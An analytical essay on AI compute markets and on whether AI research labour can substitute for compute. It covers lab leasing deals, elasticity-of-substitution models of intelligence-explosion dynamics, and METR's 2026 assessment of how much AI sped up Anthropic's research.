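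The shortage of compute could get worse. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they use each year, while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry could add compute, and would mostly be bidding for the same chips. By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30 per cent.

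Without a shortage, owning chips is much less attractive, because new chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a five-year-old chip has to rent for about 27 per cent of its original rental price to compete with a new one. An owner that buys when prices are highest could lose money on chips that still work.

Owners also keep only part of the rent that labs pay them. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, and much of the rent therefore goes to Nvidia and other suppliers. Klein counts Broadcom, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC among the main beneficiaries. Google keeps more than most owners because it designs its own chips, though it still pays other companies to make them.

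### Owning compute without having the best model

Owning more compute does not by itself make a lab better. At the end of 2025, Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used and four times as much as Anthropic used. But in May 2026, Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both in agentic coding, the skill that was bringing in the most new revenue.

Part of the explanation is that DeepMind didn't have most of Google's chips. DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as OpenAI. Google used the rest for cloud customers, advertising, search and other products. Meta similarly owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but used about half of it to recommend posts and advertisements, a business that was already very profitable. A company with many good uses for its chips gives up more when it assigns them to a lab.

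This doesn't explain why Anthropic did better than DeepMind with probably less compute. Methods, data, staff and the decision to concentrate on coding must have mattered too. Google partly made up for the loss through its shares in Anthropic and the rent it collected.

### Contracts bind the owners too

An owner can't freely take back chips that it has promised to a lab. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. A supplier that kept promised capacity for its own lab could give Anthropic grounds to leave. An owner can therefore favour its own lab mainly with chips that nobody has reserved yet.

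When prices rise, a lab that reserved capacity early on a long contract keeps paying the agreed price, and the owner misses out on the increase. SpaceX had capacity available when chips were scarce, so it could charge more. Google became one of its customers even though it owns more compute than anyone else, perhaps because it had already promised so much of its own capacity to others.

The owners depend heavily on a few tenants. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly account for more than half of the $2 trillion of future business that the major cloud providers have under contract (Idaho Business Review, *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity*, 2026). A minimum payment is worth little if the tenant runs out of money. Investors seem to have noticed this risk, as Oracle's share price fell 45 per cent in the months after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

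The largest tenants can also make owners compete for their business. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells it on all three major clouds. It spent years building software that moves work between different kinds of chips, which makes it easier to leave a supplier that charges too much. Customers can also buy from Anthropic directly. Sales through the cloud platforms fell from 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 to 44 per cent over the first nine months, which implies about 40 per cent in the third quarter.

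### Labs with data centres of their own

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack. Anthropic's filing describes a wider programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to make up a growing share of its investment in compute. Under this programme, other companies find the land, power and buildings, and run the sites to Anthropic's specifications. Anthropic leases the space and chooses the equipment, some of which it buys itself.

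Klein describes the labs as "becoming hyperscalers", but so far Anthropic has gained control of data centres more than ownership. Although it still buys little equipment itself, by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In August, it announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, to build data centres for it. The investment manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own Theseus, and Anthropic will be the main tenant (Macquarie, 2026).

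Leasing this way lets Anthropic avoid some of the cloud companies' profit margin and gives it more control over its capacity, but it also leaves Anthropic with more of the risk. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, and it would still have to pay for the electricity if better algorithms or weaker sales reduced its need for chips. Anthropic can borrow to pay part of its chip rent from Broadcom, which helps to make Google's TPUs, but the loans carry 9 per cent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

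If the plan works, Amazon and Microsoft have the most to lose, since Anthropic could move its computing out of their data centres. Google is better protected because it can sell chips as well as space. Anthropic expects to pay suppliers, including Google, another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031.

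## Whether AI researchers can stand in for compute

A lab with few chips could try to compensate by having its AI researchers choose experiments more carefully, stop bad runs early, or predict the results of large experiments from small ones. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

### The production function

Economists often describe the trade-off with this formula:

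F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, which drives the pace of algorithmic progress. K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour from people or AI. The weight of compute, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same however much of each input a lab has. Doubling both inputs doubles F.

If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make a lot of progress by adding labour alone. If σ is exactly one, the formula takes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ), and more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of the software feedback loop assumes this case. If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and adding labour to a fixed stock of chips raises output only up to a ceiling proportional to compute. As σ approaches zero, only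 the scarcer input matters.

The table weights compute and labour equally. The middle columns show how much faster research goes when a lab adds labour but no chips. The last column shows how much more labour a lab needs to match a rival's pace with a tenth of the rival's compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Labour needed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
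| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No ceiling | 2.8× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling | 10× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× | 81× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× | Can't match |
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | Can't match |

For a single lab, the rows look fairly similar. Ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 2.4 times as fast at 0.71. The difference is much larger for a lab competing against a richer one. At 0.71, the poorer lab would reach only 57 per cent of its rival's pace even with unlimited labour.

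Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for a lab that has fully automated its research and has a fixed stock of chips. They make the speed of improvement proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the lab's algorithms. Here φ equals 1 − β in Davidson and Houlden's notation, and λ again falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

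- σ above one: φ + λ > 1
- σ equal to one: φ + (1−γ)λ > 1
- σ below one: φ > 1

The last condition would mean that each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With σ below one, the loop could still run fast for a while before it neared the ceiling.

### Estimating σ from what labs buy

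Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the way labs respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs reacted by using far more compute per person, the two are probably easy to substitute. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies:

ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

H is the number of human researchers, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute and labs responded by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ would be 2.

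They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all, and fitted two versions of the model. In the first, K is research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

In the second version, labs need experiments close in size to their largest models. Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of such experiments a lab can run. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that extra labour is almost useless without more large experiments.

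The two versions disagree because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Labs bought much more compute as its unit price fell, which looks like substitution. But models grew so quickly that the cost of large experiments rose faster than wages, and labs kept paying for them, which makes it look as though labs couldn't do without them.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in the model where it matters most. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is less impressive than it looks.

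The ratio is doubtful. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in the same year attributed only about a tenth of research compute to final training runs, which would make the rest about nine times as large. The press report may have counted many experiments as training. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but over a decade labs have probably changed how they divide their compute.

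The other inputs also involve guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each lab was using. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one and so, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 300 times the present pace.

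Their second version also implies, oddly, that a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can run just as many experiments close to its own frontier if its models are also a tenth of the size. It could then learn to improve its small models as quickly as the rival improves its large ones. The lab would still be behind, because its models would be smaller and it would miss methods that work only at scale.

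### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

People who expect a compute bottleneck often take σ from other industries. One well-known estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he calls rough, gives a range of economic estimates equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply a cap on the speed of software progress on today's chips of about 2 to 100 times its current speed.

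Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. He argues that with unlimited superhuman researchers, a lab could improve every part of its software, design much better experiments and run them at smaller scales. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

He also argues that the borrowed estimates come from conditions unlike those of automated research. They usually rely on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and σ moves closer to one. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

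The borrowed estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers can become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers about what would happen if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

Perhaps Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so K in effect grows along with L. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and those don't become more plentiful. Davidson responds that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*,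 the LessWrong version of the note, pointed out that they may have become scarcer for the field as a whole but not for each leading lab, because a lab that spends a hundred times as much on each model can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists similar ways around a shortage of compute, including algorithmic work that needs no experiments. It also warns that existing estimates of the return to research come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better software.

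Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a lab could increase its effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A σ in this range would allow a powerful software feedback loop, but a lab with few chips would still be at a disadvantage. If compute and labour have equal weights, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would need between 10 and 81 times as much research labour to keep up.

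Researchers at the labs have mostly expected compute to matter a great deal. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the same 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden simulated. The five guessed that it would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights, this implies an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and about 0.93.

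Most of the five interviewees said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. Some thought better experimental design would help only a little, because labs already use their chips carefully. Others thought the gains could be very large, since a few experiments probably produce most of the value and AI might find more of those. One said small tests could have missed the value of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-2. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents, and the interviewers found all five through their own networks.

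In a newer set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants thought that generating ideas would be fairly easy for AI, but that telling good ideas from bad ones would be harder. This suggests that AI researchers could stand in for compute only if they could judge ideas without testing them, which would reduce the number of chips a lab needs.

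### Are labs already short of one input?

In a comment on Davidson's note, Greenblatt objected that the formula gives absurd answers for other starting points. If a lab had today's chips but only one slow researcher, a low σ would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make it only about four times as fast. Real labs are already far more than four times as fast as that lab would be. The formula treats its inputs symmetrically, so it would also imply that modern chips would hardly help a lab whose only computer was an abacus.

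Greenblatt thinks the historical record is also hard to reconcile with a low σ. In the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern AI boom, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute should have become so plentiful relative to labour that more of it was nearly worthless, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it rather than a growing one, as they are.

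Whitfill replied that the ratio would have changed anyway because compute became so much cheaper, and that the change in the ratio has to be compared with the change in prices. He and Wu later tried to make that comparison. Davidson accepted Greenblatt's objection to the simple version of the formula, but not to the version with near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments at a lab may have changed little in a decade, while research labour, adjusted for duplication and declining average quality, may have grown only about tenfold, so a low σ could be consistent with a change of that size.

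Davidson also defended his starting point. Labs pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither researchers nor compute seems close to worthless, whereas one of them would be in Bob's lab or the lab with the abacus.

The skill of AI researchers can also be the scarce input. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated a set of research projects on more powerful chips. The extra compute made no consistent difference, and the average score that automated reviewers gave the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to the agent's experimental design. As agents get better at designing experiments, they should be able to make more use of the chips.

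Greenblatt turned his objection into a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary companies that each use the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Similar to today's labs | Level of the world's best 100 |
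| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier lab in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after AI has taken over its research, and its 50 years represent researchers who think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if losing that much labour makes a lab ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

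Losing labour and gaining it may not have symmetrical effects. One commenter noted that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and would not know how to use them, because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been that scarce, the field would have automated far more of its experiments, and SlowCorp would do better. Greenblatt's comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much a lab suffers from losing labour, and so how much it would gain from having more.

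Others again raised the problem of near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, trained with perhaps 10²⁵ operations, and run plenty of experiments close to that size. This would cut training compute about a thousandfold, which he equates with losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That loss might be worthwhile for a lab that improves 20 times as fast as before. A lab with few chips could do the same, but a richer rival with equally good AI researchers could choose a larger model and still run as many experiments.

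The thought experiment gives good reason to think that better and faster researchers would speed up a lab a great deal. It is much weaker evidence on whether they could make up for having fewer chips, because all three companies have the same compute.

### Two labs, one with a tenth of the compute

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

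pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas case, with σ equal to one. Labour is measured as speed, so doubling it is like having every employee work twice as fast. If employees worked four times as fast, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks the formula is reasonable for changes of less than about 30-fold.

This example applies his weights to two labs. The rich lab has one unit of labour and one unit of compute, so its pace is 1. The poor lab has a tenth of the compute.

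Suppose first that all researchers are human, and the poor lab needs x times as much labour as its rival:

x^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 1
x = 10^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 6.6

Now suppose that all researchers are AIs running on each lab's own chips, and that both labs divide their chips between researchers and experiments in the same way. The poor lab has a tenth of the chips for each purpose. If its AIs are p times as productive per chip, its labour is 0.1p:

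(0.1p)^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 1
p^0.55 = 10
p = 10^(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 66

Finally, suppose that the poor lab's better algorithms also make its experiments cheaper in the same proportion:

(0.1p)^0.55 × (0.1p)^0.45 = 0.1p = 1
p = 10

Automation makes the poor lab's position worse if both labs have equally good algorithms. The poor lab would move at 35 per cent of its rival's pace with an equal human staff, but at only 10 per cent with AI researchers as good as the rival's, because it would have fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments.

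That 10 per cent is too pessimistic if additional copies of an AI duplicate each other's work. Under the harshest penalty Greenblatt mentions, having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to making them only about 2.5 times as fast. The poor lab would then move at about 21 per cent of its rival's pace. Under the same penalty, it needs a factor of about 17 if its better algorithms make each AI researcher faster, but about 1,100 if they only allow it to run more copies.

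Greenblatt is unsure about his weights, and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. With a tenth of the compute, the poor lab would need:

| Weight of labour | Weight of compute | More labour, if human | More productive AIs | More productive AIs and cheaper experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× | 10× |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 6.6× | 66× | 10× |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 215× | 2,154× | 10× |

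Several of these figures are far outside the range where Greenblatt trusts the formula. If σ is really below one, they are also too low.

If the productivity of AI researchers grows as fast as algorithmic efficiency, between threefold and tenfold a year, a 66-fold advantage in productivity is equivalent to a lead of 22 to 46 months. That is nearly twice the lead that a tenfold advantage requires. The lab with less compute has much better prospects against a rival with only twice as much. It would then need AIs 3.5 times as productive, equivalent to a lead of 7 to 14 months, or only twice as productive if experiments also needed less compute.

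Better algorithms probably reduce the compute that experiments need, but by less than the full efficiency gain, because some tests have to be large. So a lab with half its rival's compute could plausibly keep up through better methods, but a lab with a tenth would need a longer lead in methods than any frontier lab is known to have held recently.

### Cheaper AI researchers and better ones

So far, a single number has represented how productive AI researchers are, which treats a crowd of mediocre researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this is implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

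Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency, since Tadepalli treats quality and cost within a task as interchangeable.

Neither improvement is enough without the other. If AI becomes cheaper but can't do new tasks, the work that only people can do limits research output to the human staff's own output multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited free AI labour then raises output at most sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold.

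If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a lab has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, so it doesn't get the equivalent of a growing population of researchers.

The elasticity between tasks is uncertain, but Anthropic's record suggests that it isn't near zero. Kwa (2026) points out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and is a perfect complement to the rest of the job, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5, assuming that the new code is as useful as the old.

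More capable AI researchers can make up for having fewer chips. Suppose that a rich lab and a poor lab have the same human staff. The rich lab's AIs supply 100 times as much labour as its staff and can do half of the tasks. The poor lab's AIs supply only 10 times as much labour as its staff but can do 80 per cent of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the rich lab produces 5.5 times as much research labour as its staff would alone, and the poor lab produces 9.9 times as much.

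However, Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If the poor lab also has a tenth of its rival's experiment compute, its pace under Greenblatt's weights falls to about half of its rival's (1.8^0.55 × 0.1^0.45).

Tadepalli also estimated whether each kind of improvement is fast enough to sustain a software feedback loop with chips and human staff held fixed. The measure for efficiency is Davidson's ratio r, applied to AI's output per unit of compute instead of to training. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86, both in logarithms, gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one.

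For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the contribution of more training compute to the trend, the capability measure is 3.45, well above one. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations with varied inputs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

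These are rough estimates of what happens inside a lab, and a shortage of experiments would weaken the loop. But if efficiency is the tighter constraint, the number of AI researchers a lab can run still matters a great deal. A lab with fewer chips starts with fewer AI researchers and has to keep finding ways to run them on less compute.

### Settling it inside the labs

Ho and Whitfill think statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they show that the return to automated research depends heavily on the weight of compute. Companies in a competitive market would spend on each input in proportion to its weight, and labs seem to spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour would then have a weight of one-third, which would cut the return by a factor of three.

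Tadepalli reports their central estimate of that return for language models as 1.89, before multiplying by labour's weight. A weight of one-third lowers it to 0.63, and the software feedback loop fades if the stock of chips is fixed. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 gives 1.04, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. The markets for top researchers and chips are far from perfectly competitive, so spending shares are an unreliable guide to the right weight.

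Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much progress they make. A second kind of experiment would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a lab with few chips could discover most of what its rivals discover.

A lab could vary both inputs, giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers, some ten times as much experiment compute, and some both. Additional AI researchers should bring a larger percentage gain to teams with plenty of compute if σ is below one, and to teams with little compute if σ is above one.

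METR (2026) has proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget above which people make more progress per dollar than AI agents. The budget covers labour, AI use and experiments. METR tried the method on a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible, where each further one per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Outsiders can afford to run tests like this, but only a handful of companies have the chips to test whether small experiments can replace frontier-sized ones.

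## What sped up Anthropic's research in 2026

Anthropic's progress in 2026 is the best real-world test so far of whether AI labour or extra compute drives AI research. The AI systems it uses for research became much more capable during the year, and its supply of chips grew too. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company trying to find out how much faster its models were improving, and why.

### What METR could see

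METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest look outsiders have had at a frontier lab's research progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

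Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### How much faster

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dated by the day when most employees could use them. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

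The uncertainty is wider than the interval shows, because the interval covers only errors in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

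It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including unreleased models makes that less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If so, research still sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

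METR's overall judgement draws on other evidence as well. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

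### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure what did. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what had sped up the company's research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

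The timing supports METR's distinction between 2025 and 2026. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, four months after the pace picked up, so research led by AI can't explain the early acceleration. AI could still have helped by writing code for human researchers. nostalgebraist attributes the change to reasoning models, which would have reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. That fits late 2025 well, but it doesn't settle why the pace was still high a year later, which METR mainly credits to AI.

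If AI caused most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. A model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the required increase in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks Anthropic may by now need about a tenfold gain.

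In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated the gain from their best internal model at about twelvefold. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

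A small experiment gives firmer evidence that better AI speeds up research work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tuned a model, meaning that it gave an already trained model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

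Random assignment makes it likely that the better model caused the difference. But this was one well-defined task, and AI is especially good at optimising code. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it leaves out any gain from using Opus 4.6 over working unaided.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

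Readers can redraw the graph of benchmark scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the current pace to AI. METR reached its conclusions independently and could disclose where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, made the same argument in public. This suggests that Anthropic didn't speed up only by buying more chips, since rivals would learn little from the details if it had. But the evidence is weak, because a company has many reasons to keep its research figures private.

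### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but argues that AI labour caused less than half of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses to test ideas. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing ideas.

The argument uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, then:

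pace = (K × labour)^0.55 × compute^0.45

The benefit of one more chip is proportional to (K × labour ÷ compute)^0.55, so doubling K makes an extra chip about 46 per cent more useful. If the price of chips is constant, the lab should keep buying them until the benefit of one more has fallen back to its price, which happens when compute has also doubled. A K-fold gain in productivity therefore leads to a K-fold increase in research compute. The productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of K^0.55 and the extra compute by a factor of K^0.45, so AI labour gets 55 per cent of the credit and compute 45 per cent.

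Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the resulting shares, which follow directly from the formula. The last column converts each share into a speed-up, assuming that progress doubled overall:

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Speed-up from this cause alone |
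|---|---|---|
| AI labour | 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% | 1.36× |
| Extra research compute | 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% | 1.28× |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.15× |
| All together | 100% | 2× |

(The speed-ups multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

Some of what employees told METR fits this account. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not code. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can buy more compute.

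### Which assumptions matter

Tadepalli says the exact formula matters little. At a constant price, research compute would grow at the same rate as productivity under any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The split between labour and compute would then depend on how much each contributed initially.

The assumption of a constant price matters more. Extra compute must come from new chips or from chips that would otherwise train models or serve customers, and either source can become more expensive. If the price rises steeply, the lab buys less and AI labour gets more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI labour would get 80 per cent of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labour and compute are complements, as the employees' remarks suggest, AI labour's share would stay below 75 per cent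 even if the cost rose fourfold with every doubling. Anthropic paid unusually high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter, so costs were rising, but probably not that steeply.

Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust its research compute. For AI labour to get 80 per cent of the shared credit, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because how to use chips is among the most important decisions a frontier lab makes.

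The weights are the weakest part of the argument. Tadepalli considers a split of 90 to 10 in favour of labour, under which METR's conclusion would hold, and calls it implausible. Epoch AI's estimates show labs spending less on staff than on research compute, and if spending reflects what each input contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.55. But spending is an unreliable guide to the weights, and a less extreme split than 90 to 10 would also change the result. AI labour accounts for more than half of the whole acceleration once labour's weight exceeds 0.625. Greenblatt finds a weight of 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give AI labour 56 per cent and compute 24 per cent.

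### A check against Anthropic's spending

Tadepalli infers how much research compute grew from Anthropic's incentives. The company's accounts allow a rough check.

Research compute could help explain the speedup only if it grew faster than before. Anthropic's compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year, according to You's analysis, and more growth at the same rate would sustain progress without speeding it up.

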